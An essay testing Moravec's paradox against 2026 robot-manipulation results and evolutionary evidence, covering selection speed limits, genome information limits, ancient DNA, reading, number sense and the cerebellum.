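On 11 November California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. It said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. The cars could steer well, but they failed to act on what a closed road and a line of police cars meant. Doing so is closer to common-sense reasoning than to sensorimotor skill.

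### Fifteen household tasks

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 manipulation tasks that he thought would advance the state of the art, grouped into five events with a bronze, a silver and a gold task each. According to Understanding AI, most of the tasks would be trivial for an eight-year-old.

Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of them. It started with π0.6, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. It then trained the network further on each task, using examples from people operating the robot by remote control. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of data. Learning to turn a sock inside out took 176 successful demonstrations, about one every three minutes for eight hours.

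| Event | Gold task | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Go through a self-closing door with a lever handle | Succeeded |
| Laundry | Turn a dress shirt the right way out and hang it up | Could not fit its gripper into the sleeve; turned a sock inside out for silver |
| Tools | Use a key | Succeeded |
| Fingertips | Peel an orange | Needed a metal tool, which broke the rules; used a dog-waste bag for silver |
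| Wet work | Clean a greasy pan | Succeeded |

"Succeeded" here means that the robot could do the task, even if it sometimes failed. The average success rate was 52 per cent, and almost every task took the robot four to ten times as long as it would take a person.

In January 2026, Holson published a harder list that included making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. In early September, Understanding AI found no announced solution to any of these tasks. Two weeks later, the robot company Figure showed its humanoids making beds in homes they had never entered.

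### Language models take over the arms

In the summer of 2026, general language models could barely control a robot arm. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had several of them steer a simulated arm through kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. After each small movement, the model received new pictures and the gripper's force-sensor readings. The best model completed 5.5 per cent of the tasks, and many completed none.

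Specialized robot models were not much better on hard tasks. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten of them on 18 tasks with real two-armed robots, including plugging in a charger and hanging up mugs. The best model completed 12.8 per cent of its trials.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Earlier language models had mostly given high-level instructions to a separate robot model, but Astra could specify the exact positions for the gripper (Williams, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, 2026). In a simulated test by Nvidia, it succeeded 74.8 per cent of the time without fine-tuning on robot data, compared with 51.0 per cent for the best specialized model on the leaderboard (unwire.hk, *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%*, 2026). OpenAI then merged its robotics research team into its main research group.

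*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports a much larger evaluation, on 12 benchmarks and eight real robot set-ups. When a benchmark included demonstrations, Astra first studied them and wrote notes and code for itself. It could also take up to ten times the usual number of steps. It scored 81.9 per cent on the simulated part of RoboDojo, where expert human operators had scored 76 per cent within the normal limit. Astra's own score within that limit was only about a third as high, so much of its success came from noticing mistakes and trying again. Retrying was harder on real robots, because extra attempts take time and can do damage. Astra was good at picking up objects from a table but had trouble with soft materials, precise contact and long tasks.

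The tests also reward different abilities. Understanding Robots found that Astra excelled at RoboDojo tasks like arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number and struggled with tasks like inserting tubes into a rack, while the strongest specialized models did the reverse. Two smaller studies found similar weaknesses. In *VICTR* (2026), Astra always identified the right objects but was less good at choosing a grip that suited an object's shape. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), it struggled to coordinate the fingers of a robot hand around an object.

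In November 2026, Artificial Analysis gave nine language models control of a simulated humanoid robot in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* GPT-6.2 Astra played the right melody on a toy piano and got the right sum on an abacus in all ten trials of each. All nine models walked the robot through a warehouse without moving a package, while a separate controller kept it balanced. But in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and they got no laundry into the washing machine. Laurente-Ticong notes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

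Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot tests into one rating. In November, language models ranked first and second. The best model finished one in ten of the hardest tasks with real robots, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115. If progress continued for another year at its pace since September, the best model would finish nine in ten. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter. The faster forecast is based on less than three months of progress.

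### Working for months

A robot's failure rate matters much more to a household than one successful demonstration, since a failure could happen near a hot pan or a child. Figure tested its robots in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that they completed the whole task in 56 per cent of trials. A robot that did ten such jobs a day would attempt about 1,800 in six months. It would fail almost 800 times at a 56 per cent success rate, and 18 times even at 99 per cent.

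Robots that already work long hours do narrower jobs. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, Figure's robots placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 operating hours over ten months, behind additional safety barriers. Physical Intelligence (2026) reports that a robot running π0.6 packed customers' orders in a warehouse for a full shift at 96.4 per cent autonomy, with people stepping in remotely when it got stuck. If that figure is a share of working time, an eight-hour shift would need about 17 minutes of human help.

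Companies mostly reach this level one task at a time. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes collecting demonstrations, training the model, testing it on the robot and using the failures to decide what to collect next. Even a simple job can require repeated training. Understanding AI describes a pharmacy warehouse in China where a robot took about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute, and needed more training whenever the warehouse stocked a new product.

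### How much is the body's fault

A robot can fail because its body is inadequate, because it has had too little experience, or because controlling a hand is a hard problem that the human brain solves very well. Only the last reason would show that the brain is well optimized for manipulation.

Human hands are better than robot hands. They can move in about two dozen separate ways and have around 17,000 touch sensors, according to Second Thoughts. Some robot hands have as many joints, and some companies have packed thousands of sensors into a fingertip, but these sensors don't survive heavy use. Robots also overheat, because a person-sized robot produces about twice as much heat as a person and has poorer ways of losing it. Physical Intelligence's robot failed at the dress shirt because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve, so that failure isn't evidence about brains.

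Chen and colleagues tested how much the body matters by having expert human operators remotely control the same kinds of robot arm that the robot models used, on the same 18 tasks. The operators succeeded at every task, while the best model had a success rate of 12.8 per cent. The arms were therefore capable of the tasks, and nearly all of the gap came from the difference between human and model control.

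The result has limits, since the operators each had more than 1,500 hours of practice with such robots and the researchers had presumably chosen tasks that the arms could do. Still, people did not evolve to work through mechanical grippers, so the operators' skill cannot lie only in the human hand.

### How much is missing data

Robots have far less training data than language models do. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person roughly 1,700 years to read without stopping. Physical Intelligence trained its first general model, π0, on about 10,000 hours (fourteen months) of robot data.

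Earlier training helps a great deal. Figure trained two versions of its model on the same task-specific data, but first trained one of them on a large collection of human behaviour. That version completed 56 per cent of the household trials, while the other completed 9 per cent. In a similar comparison by Physical Intelligence on Holson's tasks, a standard vision-language model with the same task-specific training but no earlier robot training completed none of them.

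These experiments changed neither the robot's body nor the human brain, so the improvement is not evidence about evolution. Robots scored low in 2025 largely because people had recorded few demonstrations, so the experiments support Physical Intelligence's description of Moravec's paradox as a problem of scarce data.

Robots are short of data compared with language models, but not compared with children. A five-year-old who has been awake for twelve hours a day has had about 22,000 hours of experience, only about twice as much as π0. The child also has far better touch, chooses what to try next and was born with a nervous system that already had some useful structure. Still, children probably get so much more out of a similar number of hours partly because people learn manipulation very efficiently.

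### What the control problem shows about the brain

Some apparent control problems come from poor software around the model. In an experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms and succeeded in five of ten attempts. When researchers let the same model adjust the speed of its movements and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all ten attempts, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

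Speed is a more basic difficulty. Berman and colleagues estimated that balancing a legged robot requires about 83 decisions a second, but the language models they tested made fewer than one every two seconds. A small network can keep the robot upright while the language model plans. But grasping a slippery or floppy object requires reacting quickly while understanding what the object is, which the brain can do even though its neurons are slow.

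Moravec's measure of efficiency allows a rough comparison between Astra and the brain. In Nvidia's test, Astra's best method cost about $36.40 per success, enough to rent an H100 for 18 hours at $2 an hour. Erdil estimates that an H100 is about as fast as the brain, so if a person needs a minute for such a task, Astra used roughly 1,100 times as much computing. A simpler method worked 66.3 per cent of the time and cost $1.96 per success, which lowers the ratio to about 60. Both ratios are upper limits, since the price includes profit. Specialized models react in milliseconds on far smaller networks, but the two that Nvidia itself tested succeeded only 36.8 and 28.0 per cent of the time.

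Moravec's explanation is that robots have been slow to match human dexterity because natural selection refined it for so long. The human operators' perfect score, children's quick learning and the cost of Astra's successes all fit that explanation. The alternative is that robots mainly lacked data, durable sensors and good software, and have improved rapidly as engineers supplied them. The jump from 9 to 56 per cent and the speed of progress in the autumn of 2026 fit this second explanation.

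The second reading explains more of the delay up to 2025, while the first explains more of the difficulties that remain. Data and software have raised success rates on many tasks, but soft materials, coordinated fingers and quick reactions are still difficult even for models that can find the right object and plan what to do with it. People outperform machines in these areas even when the machines have comparable experience and probably more computing power, which is good evidence that the brain is unusually capable there. Running gives Moravec much less support, because it is a far older ability than skilled use of the hands, yet it needed only a small network.

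None of this shows that human dexterity is close to the best possible. Machines surpassed human hands long ago at tasks where every part is in a known place. Those that mount components on circuit boards can place tens of thousands an hour. Five million industrial robots were at work in 2025, most repeating movements specified in advance. As with chess and legal argument, machines did well first where the task was closed. People are still better at picking up something they have never seen before, in a room nobody has prepared.

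## Are older abilities better optimized?

Moravec's explanation of human dexterity assumes that natural selection has generally optimized older abilities better than recent ones. Age alone can't establish this, because how far selection has improved an ability depends on how long and how strongly it has acted, and on whether it could still produce a better version. A recent ability can be excellent if selection was strong and improvements could evolve easily.

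### Old abilities that selection neglected

Erdil thinks Moravec's explanation captures something important but is inadequate, and gives basic communication as a counterexample. Animals have signalled to one another for hundreds of millions of years, so if an ability's age were enough to make it well optimized, people should be superb at communicating. Yet human speech carries roughly 40 bits a second, while computers on an ordinary home internet connection can exchange 100 million or more.

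Erdil argues that an ability must be both old and valuable for reproduction to be heavily optimized. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Communication is old, but it has little reproductive value when other animals do it badly, and in Erdil's account selection for it became strong only when human culture began to change quickly. General reasoning is too new to be heavily optimized.

The communication example is weaker than it looks. Speech travels as sound from a moving tongue, so selection could never give it the capacity of an optical fibre. Selection on animal signals has also sometimes been strong, since a male songbird that sings badly may never mate.

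The second condition also lets a defender of the theory explain away any old ability that turns out to be poor by saying that it can't have mattered much for reproduction. To avoid this, we need evidence of an ability's value that doesn't come from how well animals perform it. Such evidence exists for vision. Fish that colonize dark caves often lose their eyes over many generations, which suggests that eyes have disadvantages and that selection maintains them only where there is light.

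Similar evidence suggests that selection on human thought was strong. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and it roughly tripled in size over the past two or three million years. An organ that uses so much energy would hardly have grown unless something it did helped our ancestors have more surviving children. That could have been reasoning, language or dealing with other people. So a recent ability may have been under strong selection, and Erdil's two conditions can conflict.

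### What the genome can specify

Erdil also asks what selection could have optimized in a brain, given how little information the genome holds. Recording the strength of each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses with 8 bits would take 100 trillion bytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs of four possible kinds, so each carries at most two bits and the whole genome at most about 750 million bytes. (Erdil's figure of 400 million is too low, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) Even if the whole genome described the brain, it would be too small by a factor of more than 130,000.

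Erdil concludes that genes can specify only general features: the brain's architecture, its learning rules and some basic instincts. Each person has to learn the rest. On this view, evolution shaped the design and training method of a neural network, and a lifetime of experience trains it.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, finds a similar shortfall by counting where the connections go instead of how strong they are. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is roughly 100 billion. The whole wiring diagram would therefore take

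10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Very small brains don't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so its wiring diagram needs only about 58,000 bits. Its genome holds 200 million, and the wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain.

Zador draws a different lesson from the shortfall, arguing that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Children don't seem to learn the way artificial networks do. One network was trained to answer questions about pictures using more than 10 million labelled examples. To get that many, a child would have to ask a question every waking second for more than seven months.

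The genome argument can't settle this disagreement. It rules out a genome that lists every connection, but a short rule can produce a great many connections. For example, "join each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a later paper on the same idea, treats evolution as an outer loop that adjusts the genome and learning as an inner loop that adjusts the brain. It argues that having to fit the wiring into a small genome favours simple circuits that an animal can reuse.

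The more predictable an animal's problems are, the more of its abilities it should inherit rather than learn. Zador imagines one species that performs at 98 per cent of its adult level from birth, and another that starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to learn the rest. Other things being equal, the first outcompetes the second because more of its young survive the month. Learning is more useful when conditions vary. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows. Zador also calls humans an outlier, with perhaps the longest period of learning of any animal, so Erdil's account may fit humans better than it fits colts.

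### What selection optimized in vision

People have to learn to recognize a coffee cup. If they learn much of what they can see, selection can only have optimized what lets them learn it quickly, such as the eye, the rough wiring of the visual areas and the rules by which those areas change with experience. Face recognition combines inherited and learned abilities. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them, but each individual still has to learn which face belongs to whom.

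Some of this equipment may also serve reasoning. Zador notes that the visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring, and mentions a long-standing conjecture that the whole neocortex (the large folded outer part of the brain) consists of many copies of one basic circuit. The neocortex's basic organization was in place about 100 million years ago. If selection refined a general way of learning, that refinement helps a student of algebra as much as an infant learning to see.

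The claim that vision is better optimized than reasoning is most plausible for the parts of vision that reasoning lacks. Reasoning has no organ like the eye, and it may have no counterpart to vision's useful built-in assumptions, such as that an object stays the same when it moves across the field of view. Engineers greatly improved image-recognition networks by building in that one assumption, partly in imitation of the visual cortex. But it is unclear how much of human skill at seeing comes from special equipment and how much from general learning, so we can infer little from the age of the eye about how much less optimized reasoning is.

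### How much selection could do in 100,000 years

A numerical argument for the importance of age starts from a limit on how fast selection can work. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates and defends a limit first published in 1995. It concerns how precisely selection has fixed a species' observable traits. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and later everyone has blue, the species has gained one bit. When each pair of parents has *N* offspring, the long-term gain is at most about

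log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation.

If a pair has four children and the population stays the same size, two of the children replace the parents. Selecting half of the children provides at most one bit of information per generation. With 16 children, the limit is three bits. That limit applies to all traits combined, including disease resistance, digestion and limbs as well as the brain.

At one bit per generation and 25 years per generation, 100,000 years gives 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, which is about 80 words of English text. Six million years gives 240,000 bits, or about 5,000 words. Six million years is a common round figure for the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages split, but *Dart and the Taung juvenile* gives a range of 6 to 10 million years.

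Selection usually works more slowly than the limit allows. In one of Worden's examples, a new sense organ needs 40 bits and raises the number of offspring by 20 per cent. It evolves in ten stages, each of which needs 4 bits and raises the number of offspring by 2 per cent. By chance, one animal in 16 already has the right combination for the first stage. With a 2 per cent advantage, the descendants of these animals need about 130 generations to become half the population. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, so the rate is 0.03 bits per generation. At that rate, 100,000 years would give only 120 bits.

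Older abilities had far more time to be optimized. Worden estimates that animals with brains have existed for about 100 million generations. If the nervous system gained a tenth of a bit of information per generation, it gained 10 million bits over that period, compared with 400 bits in the last 100,000 years of human evolution. This ratio of 25,000 to 1 is larger than the ratio in years, about 5,000 to 1, because many of our distant ancestors had much shorter generations than people do.

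Worden infers that human brains contain very little new design, that they are mostly primate brains with more of the same circuits, and that language must have been built mainly from existing abilities. Zador similarly finds no anatomical evidence that the human brain uses any basic principle that a mouse brain doesn't.

This supports Moravec's claim that selection has had little time to refine whatever is new in human reasoning. But it also implies that most of the machinery behind reasoning is old, and that selection had plenty of time to refine it. The number of bits also doesn't measure how useful a change is. A genetic change that made the cortex grow for longer might need very few bits and still greatly improve what the brain could do.

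### Recombination and faster limits

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay argued that sexual reproduction allows much faster gains. In his model, as Worden describes it, each position in the genome is either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good positions. If 10,000 positions are set at random, animals will average 5,000 good ones, with a standard deviation of 50. If only the fitter half breeds, the average among the parents is about 40 higher. Their children inherit that gain but again vary widely, because recombination shuffles the parents' genes, so selection can repeat the step. The gain per generation is on the order of the square root of the genome's size, so for a genome of 10⁸ bits it could be about 10,000 bits.

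Worden replies that fitness does not work like a sum, because an eye or a brain circuit needs many parts that fit together, and if one part fails completely, the others may be useless. He compares this to a product, which is zero whenever one of its factors is zero.

The reply is strong for new organs but weaker for gradual improvements. Multiplication alone isn't an obstacle. If each good variant raises fitness by 1 per cent, a hundred of them multiply it by 2.7, and each helps whether or not the others are present. The difficulty arises only when a variant helps in some combinations and hurts in others.

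Other work suggests that one bit is not a strict limit. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) explains that an older result equating the cost of selection with the information gained holds for asexual populations but fails with recombination. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, used Worden's limit in a 2007 essay, *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. A computer simulation did not seem to match that limit, and a summary of the discussion on LessWrong suggests that Worden either made additional assumptions or was wrong.

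In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a more general limit. It is proportional to the population's size and to how unequally its members reproduce, so it can be thousands of times higher than Worden's. The fastest gains come when selection on each gene is weak. Much of the effect of strong selection is to make a variant spread faster, which adds nothing to the final result. Hledík and colleagues say this is why the earlier calculations gave such strict limits.

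In one of their examples, an effective population of 10,000 accumulates 6 × 10⁸ bits in a million generations, or 600 bits per generation. They think this is unlikely, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions can undo earlier gains. The table applies the different rates to human evolution.

| Bits per generation | 100,000 years | Six million years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (Worden's sense organ) | 120 | 7,200 |
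| 1 (Worden's limit with four offspring) | 4,000 | 240,000 |
| 600 (Hledík and colleagues' example) | 2.4 million | 144 million |

The figures for each period differ by a factor of 20,000, so we can't use the speed limit to estimate how much selection has improved reasoning. Older abilities have had more time to improve, whichever rate is right. But the faster selection works, the more likely it is that 100,000 years was enough to optimize reasoning.

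### Adaptation in the past 10,000 years

Ancient DNA shows that people have evolved measurably in a much shorter time than that. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East and 6,438 modern ones. They found 479 places in the genome where selection had very probably made a variant steadily more or less common over the past 10,000 years. One variant, which raises the risk of coeliac disease, rose from almost zero to about 20 per cent of the population in 4,000 years, probably because it protected people from an infection.

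In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) tested five regions with a stricter approach and found 31 such signals: 24 in Europe, four in East Asia, three in the Americas and none in South Asia or Africa. One European signal was the variant that lets many adults digest milk, which was under strong selection until about 100 generations ago. Their method would miss about half of the variants with a 2 per cent advantage even in Europe, where they had the most data. According to both studies, variants have rarely spread to everyone. *Recurrent evolution and selection shape structural diversity at the amylase locus* reports that European farmers from the Bronze Age onwards tended to have more copies of starch-digesting genes than earlier hunter-gatherers, though some samples were small.

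In these cases, about 400 generations of selection kept an existing enzyme switched on in adults, added copies of an existing gene and changed the immune system. None of this required a new organ or brain circuit. A variant with a 1 per cent advantage needs about 920 generations, or 23,000 years, to go from 1 to 99 per cent of the population, and many such variants can spread at once. So 100,000 years is long enough to adjust a mental ability a good deal, though perhaps not to build a new one.

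Akbari and colleagues also found that a combined score of genetic variants that today go with higher intelligence test scores rose by about 0.74 standard deviations over the 10,000 years. This change in a genetic predictor within one region does not show that people became better at reasoning. The predictor comes from modern industrial societies and overlaps heavily with variants that lower the risk of diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism. Akbari and colleagues found no such trend for brain volume. If selection did act on mental abilities, those abilities were not yet at their best for the conditions of the time, but farming had just changed those conditions.

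### When more time brings no improvement

Long selection helps only while there are improvements to find. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, use a standard model to show how early they can run out. A population starts with a random genome of 5 million positions, and selection keeps any single change that raises fitness. If every position affects fitness independently, selection eventually finds the best possible genome, after changing about three-quarters of the positions. But if the effect of each position depends on all the others, evolution stops after only about

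ln(3 × 5,000,000 − 1) ≈ 17 changes.

The population is then on a local peak, where any single change to the genome reduces fitness even though much better genomes exist elsewhere. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, because a fitter genome has fewer neighbours that are fitter than it is. Real genomes fall between the two extremes.

The vertebrate eye may be stuck on a local peak. Its nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole, which causes a blind spot. The octopus eye has its fibres behind these cells and has no blind spot. Hundreds of millions of years of selection have not reversed the vertebrate arrangement, probably because animals with intermediate forms would see badly. The eye's sensitivity has almost no room to improve, since its rod cells can already respond to a single particle of light. More time under selection would make little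 difference to either the arrangement of the fibres or the eye's sensitivity.

How much we can infer from reasoning having evolved recently depends on how fast selection improves an ability. Suppose selection halves the gap between an ability and its best reachable form every 1,000 generations. After 4,000 generations only a sixteenth of the gap remains, so a far older ability is barely better optimized. But if each halving takes 100,000 generations, 97 per cent of the gap remains after 4,000. Moravec's explanation depends on something like the slower rate. Erdil takes the poor performance of AI systems on some tasks as a sign that long selection leads to much better designs, but doesn't consider it decisive.

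### Separating age from kind of ability

The usual examples of Moravec's paradox compare an old sensorimotor skill, such as vision, with a recent cognitive one, such as chess or arithmetic. The two differ in kind as well as age, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference matters. A fair test also needs old cognitive abilities and recent sensorimotor ones.

| | Sensorimotor | Cognitive |
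|---|---|---|
| **Old** | Vision: more than 500 million years | Navigation: at least 80 million years, perhaps over 400 million |
| | | Estimating quantity: at least 25 million years |
| | | Judging rivals: at least 25 million years |
| **Recent** | Upright walking: 4 to 7 million years | Written arithmetic: about 5,000 years |
| | Precision grip: roughly 2 to 3 million years | Formal logic: about 2,400 years |
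| | Speech articulation: 100,000 to 2 million years | |

Most of these dates are rough. Fossils show complex eyes in trilobites, which Worden dates to 540 million years ago. The old cognitive abilities leave no fossils, so researchers estimate their ages by comparing living species. Rats and people both have brain cells that map their surroundings by becoming active in particular places, and probably inherited them from a common ancestor about 80 million years ago. Rat pups form such a map the first time they explore outside the nest. Monkeys, like people, estimate quantities and assess rivals, which suggests that our common ancestor did too, at least 25 million years ago. Fish also do both, but may have evolved these abilities separately.

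The earliest candidate for an upright walker is *Sahelanthropus*, which lived about 7 million years ago. Williams, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Earliest evidence of hominin bipedalism in Sahelanthropus tchadensis*, argue that it walked upright, although they find its limb bones most like a chimpanzee's in size and shape. Other researchers have disputed the claim. *Parting ways* gives a safer minimum age for the human lineage of 4.4 million years, based on species widely accepted as part of it. Upright walking may not have a single starting date, since *Bringing trees back into the human evolutionary story* points out that early upright walkers still had curved fingers and long forelimbs suited to climbing.

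The dates for precision grip come from stone tools and thumb bones. The date for speech is the least certain. Worden allows up to 2 million years for the evolution of language, and contrasts this with a proposal by Johan Bolhuis, Noam Chomsky and colleagues that the key step in language evolution happened in a single event less than 200,000 years ago. Control of the tongue and lips could be older or younger than grammar.

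If an ability's age mattered most, people should be better at navigation than at precision grip. If the kind of ability mattered more, perhaps because brains are better suited to controlling bodies, the reverse should be true. Precision grip supports the second view. It has had only about 100,000 generations to evolve, yet people are very good at it compared with robots, which still struggle to coordinate their fingers. Vision has had about a thousand times as many generations, but machines learned to name objects long before they could handle them.

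This evidence is not conclusive, because a recent ability can be a small change to an old one. Primates were grasping branches tens of millions of years before anyone made a stone tool, and upright walking uses balance systems that evolved before legs. The long history of grasping may explain why human hands are so skilled, but reasoning could have benefited from older abilities in the same way.

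The recent abilities in the table also aren't comparable, because upright walking and precision grip evolved, whereas people invented written arithmetic and formal logic. Five thousand years is only 200 generations, and for most of that time few people could calculate on paper. A fairer counterpart to long division would be playing the piano, which also takes years of practice. A fairer counterpart to upright walking would be a mental ability that evolved over the past few million years, such as planning a hunt or imagining what would happen if a plan failed. Such abilities are much harder to date than walking because they leave no trace in fossil bones.

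## Is abstract reasoning a separate, recent ability?

Moravec treats reasoning as one distinct and recent ability. But the ability to plan a hunt probably evolved, while people invented long division, so it matters to his argument which parts of reasoning are new.

Moravec's original view was that reasoning is a new biological ability that selection could keep improving. A rival view is that brains evolved to find food, make tools and deal with other people, and that people later learned through culture to use the same abilities to read, calculate and prove theorems. A third view is that human brains do much the same things as ape brains but can hold and combine far more information.

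### Paperwork with a forager's brain

Moravec's later account of clerical work fits the second view better than his own earlier one. In a 2000 essay, he wrote that clerks recognize symbols as their ancestors recognized berries and mushrooms, handle pencils as their ancestors handled hunting sticks, and learn to multiply much as villagers learned to cook or make tents. He added that when clerks guess the next digit in a long division, they may be using a sense of proportion that once helped people share out food.

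These skills are good, but they are poorly suited to paperwork. A gatherer who drops a berry loses almost nothing, while a clerk who misses a digit can ruin the whole calculation. Foragers also have to notice faint signs of food or danger, but a clerk has to ignore the smell of the ink, noise down the hall and any family worries. Moravec concluded that clerical work is hard mainly because people must suppress so much mental activity to do it.

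If reasoning is an immature ability, more generations of selection should improve it. But if the human brain is already highly refined for other tasks, people would be slow at arithmetic however long their brains had been evolving. This would also explain why the brain is so inefficient at arithmetic, even if every part of it is excellent at what it evolved to do.

### Reading and the visual cortex

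Moravec offered only analogies, and his essay doesn't show that people use the same brain circuits for numerals as for berries. The evidence is better for reading. Writing is about 5,000 years old, and until recently few people could read, so a brain area for it cannot have evolved. Yet brain scans of practised readers show a patch on the underside of the left hemisphere that responds strongly to written words, and it is in nearly the same place in everyone.

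The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen explain this with their neuronal recycling hypothesis. They propose that a cultural invention can spread only if it fits the existing human brain. Each new skill takes over circuits that do something similar and can still change. Reading takes over part of the visual cortex that would otherwise recognize faces and objects. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing*, which tested the idea on monkeys that had never learned letters, notes that neurons in this region respond to complex shapes despite changes in size and position. Readers need this ability to recognize the same letter in a headline and a footnote.

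Beyond claiming that learning changes the brain, the hypothesis in its strict form holds that the older function partly survives and that the old circuits limit what people can easily learn. *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* describes the theory's core tenet as competition between words and faces for the same tissue. The monkey study leaves open whether learning sometimes just replaces a function that the brain wasn't using. In those cases, we could learn little about the new skill from the older function.

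Reading doesn't fit a simple link between how old an ability is and how well people perform it. It is as recent and as symbolic as written arithmetic, but a skilled adult reads about four words a second with hardly any effort. Neither age nor selection can explain why reading is easier than arithmetic. A likelier reason is that recognizing words is close to what the visual cortex already does, while no part of the brain does anything close to carrying digits.

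### The dispute over a number sense

Many researchers think arithmetic has an ancient basis. Babies a few days old can tell two objects from three. At six months they can tell 8 from 16, though not 8 from 12. Many animals can also compare quantities, and some neurons in a monkey's brain respond most to particular quantities. In people, the intraparietal sulcus, a fold towards the back of the brain, is active both when they compare groups of dots and when they compare written digits. Supporters of neuronal recycling suggest that schoolchildren adapt this old system to exact arithmetic.

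The cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez, in *Is There Really an Evolved Capacity for Number?* (2017), objects that estimating a quantity isn't yet using numbers. A number such as seven is exact, always different from six and eight, and people can name it and add it to other numbers. He compares arithmetic to snowboarding. Snowboarders rely on an evolved sense of balance, but they also need boards, warm clothes, ski lifts and lessons. Their reliance on balance doesn't mean that humans have an evolved capacity for snowboarding.

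His best evidence comes from languages. In a survey of 189 Aboriginal Australian languages, 139 had no number words above three or four, and another 21 stopped at five. Speakers of Mundurukú, an Amazonian language, looked at groups of dots and said how many there were. One and two were the only quantities for which more than 90 per cent used the same word. Above four, they increasingly used a word like "some". If exact number were part of human biology, as walking is, we would expect every healthy community to use it.

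Núñez also thinks researchers read too much into experiments with trained animals. Teaching a monkey to match quantities can take more than four months and 20,000 trials, which is training no monkey gets in the wild. Afterwards, the monkey is right 75 per cent of the time when the quantities are in the ratio 3 to 4.

Brain imaging provides some evidence for each side. In one study, Chinese and English speakers did simple sums with the same digits. The Chinese speakers showed more activity in an area that helps to plan movements, and the English speakers showed more in areas that usually handle language. Núñez takes this as evidence that culture shapes even the basic circuits for arithmetic. But the comparison shows only where the two groups differed, so both could also have been using the intraparietal sulcus.

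*The Enculturated Move From Proto-Arithmetic to Arithmetic* takes a middle position, in which people inherit a rough feeling for quantity and culture turns it into arithmetic. Much of the disagreement is about whether to call that feeling "number", and Moravec's argument doesn't depend on the answer. The inherited system compares quantities by their ratio, so it separates 80 from 160 about as easily as 8 from 16. An animal that can only tell quantities apart when their ratio is at least 3 to 4 would often confuse 90 with 100. Selection might make these estimates finer, but long multiplication requires an exact answer, so there is little reason to see the inherited system as an early form of exact arithmetic that selection is still perfecting.

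### Did thinking and movement evolve separately?

Reading and arithmetic are inventions, so they can't show whether the older, evolved parts of reasoning are distinct from sensorimotor skill. Brain anatomy gives some indirect evidence. People usually attribute human thought to the neocortex, while the cerebellum, a densely folded structure at the back of the brain, is best known for controlling movement. The human cerebellum has about four times as many neurons as the neocortex.

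*Rapid evolution of the cerebellum in humans and other great apes* (Barton and Venditti, 2014) compared the sizes of the cerebellum and neocortex in monkeys, apes and humans, and used their family tree to estimate how fast each structure had changed on every branch. The two generally grew together, but in apes the cerebellum grew faster than the neocortex would predict. The human cerebellum is 31 per cent larger than it would be if it followed the pattern in monkeys, a difference of about 16 billion neurons, as many as in the entire human neocortex.

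Barton and Venditti suggest that the growth began when large apes had to swing below branches and plan routes through the trees. A larger cerebellum may later have helped apes and humans learn long sequences of actions, such as those needed to make a tool, and perhaps to form sentences. In *A cerebellar substrate for cognition evolved multiple times independently in mammals*, Smaers, Turner and colleagues (2018) found that primates whose outer parts of the cerebellum are larger relative to the rest of it also tend to differ on measures of general cognition. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, quoted in Scientific American's *Evolution Did Not Snap the Brain Together like LEGOS*, concludes from the joint evolution of the two structures that the division between thinking and acting is "artificial".

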